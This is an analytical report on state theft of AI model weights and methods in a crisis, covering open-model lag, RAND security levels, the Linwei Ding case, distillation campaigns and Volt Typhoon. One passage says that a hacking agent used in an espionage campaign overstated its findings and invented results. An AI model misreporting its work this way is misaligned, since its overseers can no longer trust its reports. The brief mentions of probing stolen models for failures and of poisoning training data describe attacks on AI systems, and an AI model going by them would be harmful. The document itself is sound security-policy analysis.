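Other uses look less urgent. Open models are probably good enough for intelligence analysis, such as translating and sorting intercepted messages, that a better one would mainly save analysts some time. The fear about weapons has mostly concerned amateurs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A state with its own weapons laboratories would gain less from that kind of help, and a new weapon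 usually takes longer to develop than a crisis lasts.

The thief could also use the stolen model to look for weaknesses. If American companies or armed forces rely on the model, the thief can test inputs on a private copy until some make it fail, without the developer seeing the attempts. This takes few chips and is useful even if the stolen model is no better than the thief's own. A free model can't substitute for the stolen one. The benefit lasts only while the Americans keep using a similar version.

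Finally, a developer could train the stolen model further. This would suit Chinese companies, which have far less computing power than their American rivals and would be starting from a model that might have cost a billion dollars to develop. But the benefits would take months to arrive, so this is as good a reason to steal weights in peacetime as in a crisis.

### What the thief needs besides the file

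If each accelerator, the kind of chip that runs AI models, holds 140 gigabytes, one working copy of a 2-terabyte model needs at least 15 of them, and a hundred copies need 1,500. China has far more than that. Its accelerators are already in use, but many are running weaker models, and China would lose little by replacing those with a stronger model of similar size. A shortage of chips would seriously limit work that needs a very large number of copies, such as searching all of an enemy's software for flaws. Chips would become scarcer if the conflict stopped imports.

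A thief may also lack the software that lets a closed model run efficiently and use tools. The espionage campaign of 2025 suggests that a state can build much of this itself. The group behind it built a framework to direct Anthropic's agent, largely from open-source tools. A bigger problem was that the agent tended to overstate its findings and invent results, so people had to check its work. A stolen model would probably have similar faults. Skilled hackers and engineers are best able to catch them, and Russia did not have enough of these people in 2022.

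The stolen copy also goes out of date, because the lab keeps improving its model and the thief doesn't receive the improvements.

### The free alternative

How fast a stolen model loses its value depends on how closely open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index, which combines many capability tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities higher, at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model.

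Even those figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied in full to Epoch's four months, the true lag would be nearly eight months. The analysis also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often access open models through outside companies that may run them badly.

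The lag could also grow during a crisis. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, cutting off Chinese users would also slow progress on the free models, and the stolen model would keep its advantage longer.

The table below subtracts the time needed to copy the weights, and another 30 days to get them working, from the closed model's lead over the best open-weight model. The theft is assumed to begin when the lead is at its full length. The 30 days are a guess, and so is the 12-month lead in the last row, which represents an unreleased model far ahead of anything public.

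| Lead over the best free model | 44-hour transfer | 12-day transfer | 185-day transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (all capabilities) | 90 days | 80 days | None |
| 6.5 months (cyber) | 166 days | 156 days | None |
| 12 months (invented) | 333 days | 323 days | 150 days |

If the transfer takes 185 days, a thief who steals a model four or even six and a half months ahead of the freely downloadable ones ends up with a model no better than those. If the stolen model is a year ahead, the thief still has a five-month advantage when the transfer finishes. By this measure, limits on output give the least protection to the models with the longest leads, which need it most.

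Stealing weights during a short crisis is less useful, because the gain ends with the crisis. If a blockade lasts 60 days and the theft starts on the first day, a 44-hour transfer and a month of preparation leave 28 days to use the weights. A government that expected a crisis would gain more by stealing the weights shortly before it began.

Theft is worth most when the closed model has a large lead, when it can do something of military use that free models can't, and when the thief has enough spare computing power to run it widely. Stealing a new model that is very good at finding software flaws comes close to meeting these conditions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic has said that a preview version of its strongest model, working alone, found critical flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. But Anthropic and its partners had that model first and could start fixing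 the flaws, so a thief might still get it too late to exploit them. If the lead is only four months and the stolen model is mainly a better office assistant, a crisis hardly raises its value.

American intelligence services may not always be able to download the best Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee believes China's open-weight strategy has entered a "monetization phase". If Chinese developers began to keep their best models closed, American services would have more model weights to steal.

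### The public record

No government or company is known to have confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and there appears to have been no such case between then and November 2026.

Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both the LLaMA and Mistral models are now far behind the frontier, and neither leak appears to have been carried out by a foreign state.

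Many experts nevertheless think that a determined state would succeed. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a congressional hearing that "We are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to steal them, according to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank the field's needs. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services. These are opinions about how vulnerable the labs are, not evidence that anyone has stolen from one.

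The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against theft if such thefts usually become public. If half of them did, three thefts would all stay secret 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent if one in ten did. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public, which suggests the lower rate. A lab that discovered a theft might also tell only the government, or nobody. In April 2026, nine AI companies were sent letters asking whether they had policies to notify the government when they detected security threats, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). The lack of public cases is therefore fair evidence against frequent, careless theft, but very weak evidence against one or two careful thefts.

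The behavior of Chinese companies may be a better clue. American agencies accuse six of them of large-scale distillation, which a company would have little reason to do if it already had the weights. This suggests that those companies don't have them. It is weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model to themselves.

Better evidence may come from hidden marks in the weights that let an owner recognize its model after a theft. Brown and colleagues tested several defenses and found this one effective and cheap. It works best when the thief sells or shares the model, because the owner can then examine it. A military that ran the model only inside its own facilities might never give the owner that chance.

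## Stealing algorithmic secrets

A lab can hide a mark in its model's weights to recognize a stolen copy later, but it can't mark most ideas this way. If a rival's next model is unusually cheap to train, the lab may suspect a leak, though the rival's engineers could have found the same method themselves. Stolen methods also take time to become useful, so it is less clear for algorithmic secrets than for weights that a crisis raises the value of theft.

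### Why methods are harder to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic secrets by the stage at which a lab uses them. Some, such as a better architecture, improve the main training run. Post-training methods improve an existing model, usually at low cost. Inference methods make a finished model faster or cheaper to run, or improve its answers.

Better methods can replace a lot of hardware. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. At that rate, a lab whose methods are a year ahead gets about as much from one chip as its rival gets from three. But much of that progress was never secret. Google researchers, for example, published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in 2017. A thief gains only from methods that the lab has kept secret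 and the thief's own engineers haven't yet worked out.

Unlike a model's weights, an important idea may fit in a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop said that an idea as valuable as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Limits on outgoing traffic can delay a theft of weights by months, but they are useless against the theft of ideas, because even at one megabit per second, 2,000 pages of plain text could be sent out in under a minute.

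Methods are also spread across many places. A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, but its researchers need to know the methods to do their work, so these end up in code, design documents, chat messages, slides for executives and people's memories. Some of the most useful knowledge is about what doesn't work. An engineer who remembers which expensive experiments failed can help a new employer avoid repeating them, without carrying any files that a search could find.

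Some secrets are harder to steal because they are complex. A complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief who knows only the general idea may never get it to work. Other secrets are easy to work out by using the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They see no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to protect, so a lab can't rely on guarding only a few obviously valuable secrets.

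### RAND's five insight security levels

Twenty experts, half of them in person, contributed to RAND's May 2025 workshop in San Francisco. They rated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker and how well different defenses would work. The resulting catalog has 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones are former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoned training data that makes a model later give secrets away. Most of these six need little or no hacking.

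RAND then defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, modeled on SL1 to SL5 for weights. Each level builds on the one below it and on the matching SL. From ISL2 upward, the levels depend increasingly on compartments, which are sets of secrets that only certain people may see.

| Level | Attacker | What a lab adds, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | OC1: amateurs | Little beyond the usual protections for weights, mainly software that detects intruders |
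| ISL2 | OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures for departing staff, and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| ISL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, monitoring for unusual staff behavior, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state services | Research networks with no internet connection, soundproofed and shielded rooms, two-person access, strict travel rules |
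| ISL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated sites, cleared staff, no remote work, nobody with access to two of the most sensitive compartments |

RAND defines ISL4 as a system that "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but ISL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. So even a lab that did everything in the table would have no assurance of stopping a state's top-priority operation.

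One gap is that a foreign agent planted as an employee remains difficult to find at ISL4, although encryption between compartments should limit the agent to one area of research. ISL4 also includes "canary traps", false details that a lab plants to trace leaks, which are the closest equivalent to a hidden mark in the weights. At ISL5, the compartments become a problem because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

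The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels and disagreed about the upper ones. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community, who probably have more experience with state espionage, mostly thought them essential against states. Those who wanted strong security accepted that it would do great harm to research, and those worried about that harm accepted that the threat was real. Only one of the twenty was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is a better guide to what would stop a spy than to how much those measures would slow the lab.

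Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a lab can't quickly add many of the measures for higher security levels. Constructing secure buildings and vetting staff can take years, and some measures may need government help. A lab that began a crisis at ISL2 might improve its monitoring and tighten its rules within weeks, but it would not reach ISL5 before a blockade ended.

### An insider at Google

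The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the best-documented case of an insider taking AI secrets to China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on January 29, 2026, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

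The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a special network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They covered building and running the machines that train models, a part of AI development that outsiders find hard to copy.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the prosecutors' claim that an intern used Ding's Google ID card to make it seem he was at the office while he was in China promoting his company.

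On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven economic espionage convictions and acquitted him on those counts. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, whereas theft of trade secrets does not. Chhabria wrote in the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". Nothing at the trial indicated that his colleagues in China were affiliated with that government, or that he meant to give it the secrets.

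In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nearly six years. The sentence was still above the standard range, which NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives as zero to six months. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

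On October 19 the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including MiraclePlus, a startup program it accused of funding Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

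The case is now weak evidence of Chinese state espionage, but much stronger evidence of how easily methods can leave a company. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for about a year at one of the world's largest technology companies. Google detected it only after the pages were gone. A trained agent would presumably be more careful than Ding, and a state in a crisis could also coerce unwilling employees.

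It is less clear whether the theft was of much use to anyone. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defense lawyer has reason to play down the theft, but a description of Google's chips is of little use to a company without engineers who can adapt the design and a factory that can make the chips.

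### Learning from a rival's answers

A company can also distill a rival's stronger model, without a spy or a break-in, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use the answers. The company can have the stronger model write training examples, or prompt it to reveal its step-by-step reasoning and train on that. It can also use the stronger model to remove errors from its own data, or to grade its own model's attempts at a task during training. For hard tasks, such as converting a large program to another programming language, only a very capable model can grade reliably.

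In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not look very unusual. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to CNAS.

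In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named, and said the campaigns had also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports the agencies' claim that the companies had been doing this since at least late 2024. They used "transfer stations", gray-market services that hide where a request comes from.

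A company gets some of the original model's skill this way, at the tasks it asked about. It doesn't get the weights or learn the training data, the architecture or most of the methods that made the model good. When the American lab releases a better model, the company has to start asking again. Defenses around the weights don't help, because the lab's own servers send out the answers. The company deceives the lab about who is asking and what they will do with the replies.

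Distillation is common. OpenAI sells tools for it, and American developers regularly distill their own large models into smaller ones. The US government objects to the false accounts and the scale. According to CNN, China's embassy in Washington called the American "hyping" of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded. Neither reply addresses details such as the 24,000 accounts.

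The American agencies say that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. This claim is harder to establish than the existence of the campaigns. CNAS, which wants a firm response, concedes that nobody can properly measure distillation's effect. Doing so would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have.

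CNAS relies partly on volume instead. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model imitates good solutions. If the three companies divided the extracted tokens equally, each would have 50 to 133 billion, which is 8 to 21 times as many. That is a difference of about one order of magnitude, not the "orders of magnitude" that CNAS claims would remain after a split. This is still a lot of data, but volume is a poor measure of how much a model learns from it.

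CNAS also argues that competitive companies would be unlikely to run such campaigns if they didn't work. That is a good reason to think the answers are worth more than they cost. But asking questions costs little compared with developing a frontier model, so it could be worthwhile even if most of the companies' progress came from their own research.

In a crisis, distillation would be one of the first sources China lost, because the US government would probably cut off Chinese users. The agencies already advise companies to give suspected distillers less useful answers, or to secretly switch them to a weaker model. Data collected earlier would remain useful, so a Chinese company that expected a crisis would have reason to collect as much as it could beforehand. Once Chinese companies lost access, their government would have more reason to steal the methods themselves.

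### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

The best-known wartime theft of methods is Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs. Spies in Britain told Moscow in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with a British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans first tested it. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed on information about the same design, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied cruder sketches.

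The Manhattan Project had guarded sites, censored mail and strict compartments. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that scientists there discuss problems across divisions, because they couldn't design the bomb otherwise. An AI lab at ISL5 would face much the same choice between compartmentalizing research and letting its researchers collaborate. Ordinary access controls would not have stopped the Soviet spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who acted out of political conviction and had authorized access.

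The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the design closely followed the American one. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judges that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which means it saved them two or three years. A congressional committee estimated in 1951 that the spies had saved them at least 18 months. Both estimates are guesses about what would have happened without the spying, but they are fairly close.

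Soviet spies could not supply uranium, reactors or factories to make plutonium. Holloway recounts that Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and that the head of the Soviet project later thought this uranium had saved about a year. Similarly, a state that steals AI algorithms still needs the computing power to use them.

The theft also came far too late to help the Soviet Union during the war. Fuchs handed over the bomb design about two months before Japan surrendered, and the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. It had stolen the secrets from an ally and used them in the rivalry that followed. The case is therefore good evidence that a determined state can steal methods in wartime, but not that it can use them before the war ends.

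The comparison is misleading in other ways. The 1945 bomb design was still worth copying in 1949, while an AI method may be public or obsolete within a year. The bomb also gave the Soviet Union an entirely new capability, whereas China already has strong models and would gain an improvement. But an AI company can try a stolen training method as soon as it has spare chips, while the Soviet Union had to build an industry to produce plutonium before it could use the bomb design.

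### Weeks or years

Whether stolen methods are worth more than stolen weights depends mostly on how long the thief can wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stolen weights take a month to copy and set up, and are then worth 10 units a month until free models catch up at the end of the sixth month. Stolen methods take nine months to produce a better model, and are then worth 4 units a month for two years, after which the thief's own engineers would have found them anyway. A thief short of chips gets half as much from the methods. The table shows the cumulative gain.

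| Months since the theft | Weights | Methods | Methods, with too few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 50 | 12 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 36 | 50 | 96 | 48 |

The stolen methods become worth more than the stolen weights after about 21 months, but they never quite do if the thief has too few chips. If a two-month crisis tripled the value of everything the thief could use during it, the weights would be worth 30 in that time and the methods would still be worth nothing. A short crisis therefore adds almost no reason to steal methods of this kind.

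Some stolen methods would help a thief much sooner. If a lab has found a way to run models at half the cost, a thief could apply it to existing models, perhaps within weeks, and run twice as many copies on the same chips. The thief could also try post-training methods on a model it already has, and these can produce large gains without a full new training run. Such secrets could be very useful in a crisis, particularly if chip imports had stopped. The thief might also learn some of them by stealing a model's weights, which can reveal part of how the lab made it.

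In a long war or rivalry, methods may be the better target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. A thief who obtained it before publication could have used it to improve every later model. They also argue that stolen methods can help a country offset a hardware disadvantage.

However, the victim keeps its methods, so stealing them can close a gap in methods but not a gap in computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for AI. If American methods were also a year ahead, and so made each chip three times as productive, the total advantage would be 48 to 1. Stealing all those methods would reduce it to 16 to 1. China would reach any given capability sooner, which may be all its government wants, but it would not catch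 up this way.

The same arithmetic favors American spies. If a Chinese lab found a way to triple what it got from each chip and kept the method secret, an American intelligence service could steal it and pass it to companies with 16 times as much computing power. Chinese developers may well make such discoveries because they have had to economize on chips, though for now they publish many of them.

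## Volt Typhoon and access planted in advance

A crisis over Taiwan might last only weeks, but a top-priority operation against a well-defended network can take years. The third premise is that the attacking state gained part of the access it needs before the crisis. The best evidence for this is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to the Chinese state. The group has spent years inside American utilities and telecommunications companies. It is much less clear that Volt Typhoon, or any group like it, has access to a frontier lab.

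### Prepositioning and espionage

To the victim, prepositioning, or keeping hidden access for later disruption, looks a lot like espionage, because both kinds of intruder steal passwords, map the network and try to stay hidden. The target is usually the best clue to the intruder's purpose. A small town's water department, for example, has almost no information worth stealing, but a hostile military might one day want to shut it down.

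Volt Typhoon is usually contrasted with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group. In October 2024 the US government announced that Salt Typhoon had broken into major American phone and internet companies. According to Stanford FSI's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, the hackers copied conversations and gained the ability to track American intelligence and police officers around the country. This was ordinary espionage on a very large scale. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* treats Salt Typhoon as an operation to gather intelligence. It attributes Volt Typhoon to military hackers and treats it as a demonstration that China could sabotage American forces.

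The choice of target is a less useful clue to an intruder's intent when the target is worth both spying on and disabling. A phone network is one example, and Salt Typhoon's access could presumably serve either purpose. A frontier lab is another, since it has weights to steal and training runs to stop. If a lab found a Chinese intruder in its network, it could infer little about the intruder's plans from having been targeted.

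### The first discoveries

According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Volt Typhoon began breaking into organizations on Guam and the US mainland in mid-2021. Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, has large military bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. On May 24, 2023, Microsoft published a report on the group, and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued an advisory. The victims included utilities, transportation companies, government bodies and schools. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

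The hackers had hidden their traffic by sending it through the KV botnet, a network of hijacked home and small-office routers. Most were old models that no longer received security fixes. Lumen, an American telecommunications company, described the botnet in December 2023 and blocked it on its own network. The same month, the FBI used a court order to delete the malicious software from hundreds of American routers. Officials announced the operation at the end of January 2024. According to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024), they warned Congress that China now seemed willing to shut down American infrastructure and cause panic.

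A week later, on February 7, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies published a second advisory with much more evidence. They now had high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. They had confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and found signs that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. That would put the earliest break-ins in about 2019, two years before the date usually given for the start of the campaign.

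The agencies based their conclusion partly on the choice of victims and partly on what the hackers did inside their networks. After collecting passwords, the hackers often did very little, apparently to keep the access for later. They copied diagrams of control equipment, including electrical switchgear. At one water utility, they moved through the network for nine months, reached a server close to the control systems, and found saved connection settings for treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

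The best-described case is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a municipal utility in Massachusetts. The FBI alerted its managers in November 2023. Dragos, a security firm that worked on the response, reported in 2025 that the hackers had been in the network for more than 300 days. They had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the electrical grid, but no sensitive customer data. A criminal would normally have wanted that data or a ransom, and a spy looking for state secrets had little reason to spend ten months in a utility that serves two small towns.

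### Silent Train

The takedown of the KV botnet didn't end the campaign. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that JDY, the part of the botnet that searched the internet for vulnerable machines, went silent for only about fifteen days after Lumen exposed the botnet. ITPro's *Security experts sound alarm over 'expanded' China-linked botnet* reports that JDY has since doubled in size, to 1,500 devices.

Volt Typhoon had also started on a replacement for the KV botnet before the FBI acted. On October 28, 2026, Lumen's research unit, Black Lotus Labs, described Silent Train, its name for a method the group had used for about three years to build temporary relay chains. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the hackers could assemble a new chain in under two minutes. They used it for an average of about four hours and then removed their traces. Up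 to six hops separated the hacker from the victim, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*. The last hop was a hijacked device inside the United States, so the traffic looked domestic to the victim.

Black Lotus Labs counted more than 27 classes of hijacked device. It also tied the campaign to at least four confirmed zero-days and one probable one, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Zero-days are hard to find, and a group that uses one risks losing it. China's government may get them more easily than most. Chinese law makes researchers submit newly discovered flaws to the government before telling the companies that could fix them, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress.

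Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including government bodies, defense contractors, satellite operators, IT firms, and water, energy and transportation organizations. Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent targets. Lumen's researchers think this fits an effort to prepare for a crisis, because the three states have military bases, contractors and logistics networks that support American operations in the Indo-Pacific. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the group's recent targets also include Energy Department facilities and several utilities.

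Michael Horka, who led the research, warned against treating the findings as "a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity." The number of victims could be much higher, since Lumen can study only the traffic it sees and the chains disappear within hours. A count of victims is also a poor measure of what Volt Typhoon could switch off, because an intruder who can read a water company's email may still be far from being able to control its pumps.

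### Why the access lasts

Volt Typhoon prefers to log in with stolen passwords and use the administrative tools already on the victim's machines, which specialists call "living off the land." Security software can detect malicious programs that an intruder installs, but this activity can look like a technician's routine work. In several of the Silent Train cases, the hackers also erased or altered the logs that would have recorded their actions.

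The relays make it hard to keep a known intruder out, because a utility that blocks one address will see the next connection come from somebody else's router. In April 2026, CISA and its partners called such networks a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable" way to connect, in an advisory quoted by Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Another Chinese relay network, LapDogs, was running on new servers within a month of its old ones going offline, even though security firms had exposed it twice. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) explains that two researchers found the new servers because the operators had reused an old file name.

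Volt Typhoon also targets management systems, the software administrators use to control many machines at once. A hacker who takes over such a system can control those machines without breaking into each one. In 2024 the target was Versa Director, which internet and IT providers use to run their customers' networks. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that Lumen found four American victims and one elsewhere, and attributed the break-ins to Volt Typhoon with medium confidence. Although there were only five victims, each was a provider with customers of its own.

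Defenders sometimes find even well-hidden access, so a state that wants access in a crisis needs spare footholds. Suppose defenders have a fixed chance *d* each month of finding and removing any one foothold, and the crisis begins two years after the break-in. If the state has *n* independent footholds, at least one survives until the crisis with probability 1 − (1 − (1 − *d*)^24)^*n*.

| Monthly chance of discovery | 1 foothold | 10 footholds | 50 footholds |
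|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 8% | 56% | 98% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 21% |

These rates are invented, though 10 percent a month would give an average lifetime of ten months, about as long as the intrusion in Massachusetts lasted. The columns for 10 and 50 footholds overstate the attacker's prospects, because defenders who discover one foothold often learn how to find others. Still, a state that only wants to be able to cause trouble somewhere in the country can lose most of its footholds and have enough left, while the first column better describes a state that wants to reach one particular building.

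### The dispute over intent

American officials have become more certain about Volt Typhoon's purpose. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said in October 2026 that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing," according to ExecutiveGov. The evidence for that intention is mostly circumstantial.

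Some of that evidence is stronger than the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that espionage and prepositioning seem equally likely at first. A service preparing for sabotage would steal a utility's grid layout in 60 percent of its break-ins, and an ordinary spy would do so in 10 percent. Finding that the hackers took the layout then raises the probability of prepositioning from 50 to 86 percent. A long, quiet stay in the network barely raises it, because a spy would want that too.

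Much of the record also fits espionage. Lumen (2023) called the KV botnet essential to "strategic intelligence collection operations." A Lumen researcher said the hackers behind the Versa break-ins had targeted internet companies to watch their customers, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Exploited Bug to Compromise Internet Companies, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2024). Most of the targets in the Silent Train campaign were government bodies, defense contractors and universities with defense ties, all of which hold information useful to spies. There is no public case of Volt Typhoon shutting anything down.

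The two readings are compatible. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes American officials as saying that the same targets are useful both for gathering intelligence and for causing physical damage. A military that might attack a port has to study it first, and it can do so without having decided to attack. The break-ins at small utilities are the hardest to explain as espionage alone, so the American reading is probably right about those. It is less convincing as an explanation of everything the group does.

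The most direct evidence is a second-hand account of remarks by Chinese officials. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that, at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the hacking of American infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. The newspaper's sources described the remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but said most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. If accurate, the account supports the American reading better than any stolen diagram does, but it depends on what unnamed people remembered and on how one side understood the other. China would also have had a reason to let the Americans believe the worst, since a threat can deter even if the access behind it is poor.

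China's embassy in Washington said in August 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a gang of cybercriminals without a state sponsor. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center went further in a series of reports that year, claiming that American agencies had invented the threat. The criminal explanation is hard to believe, because a gang would be unlikely to spend 300 days in a utility's network without trying to make money from it.

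China accuses the United States of the same thing. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and had attacked the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the center that keeps the country's official time, on which communications, finance and power systems depend. China has published little evidence that outsiders could use to check these claims.

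However, the general accusation is believable. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the United States had prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. The preparations included placing implants in Iranian networks. In 2019 the newspaper reported that American hackers had put potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid, but President Trump denied it. In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, Trump described what he had told Xi Jinping about hacking. His account included the words "But we do plenty," as quoted in CFR's *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*.

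This history makes it more likely that Volt Typhoon is prepositioning, because it shows that a capable military regards such access as a normal precaution. It also suggests that having the access is weak evidence that a state will use it, since the United States never carried out Nitro Zeus.

A state might also want the access for leverage. The Cipher Brief's *America Is Digitally Fragile* argues that campaigns like Volt Typhoon are meant to limit what Washington dares to do before any fighting starts. But a threat works only if the victim knows about it, and a victim who knows too much can remove the access. The state could get around this by hinting vaguely at the access in a private meeting.

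### "The Cyber Gap"

*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, came out of a year-long study by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, with former officials and industry experts. It accepts the view that China wants both leverage in peacetime and the ability to cause havoc in a war. It blames the United States for much of its own exposure, because American companies sell insecure products, utilities have put off replacing old equipment, and government policy has been unsteady. It argues that AI has made the problem more urgent because models can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them, though the same models could also help repair software.

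They make eighteen recommendations under four headings:

- **Visibility.** The government should require large technology providers to share information about Chinese campaigns, and put sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure.
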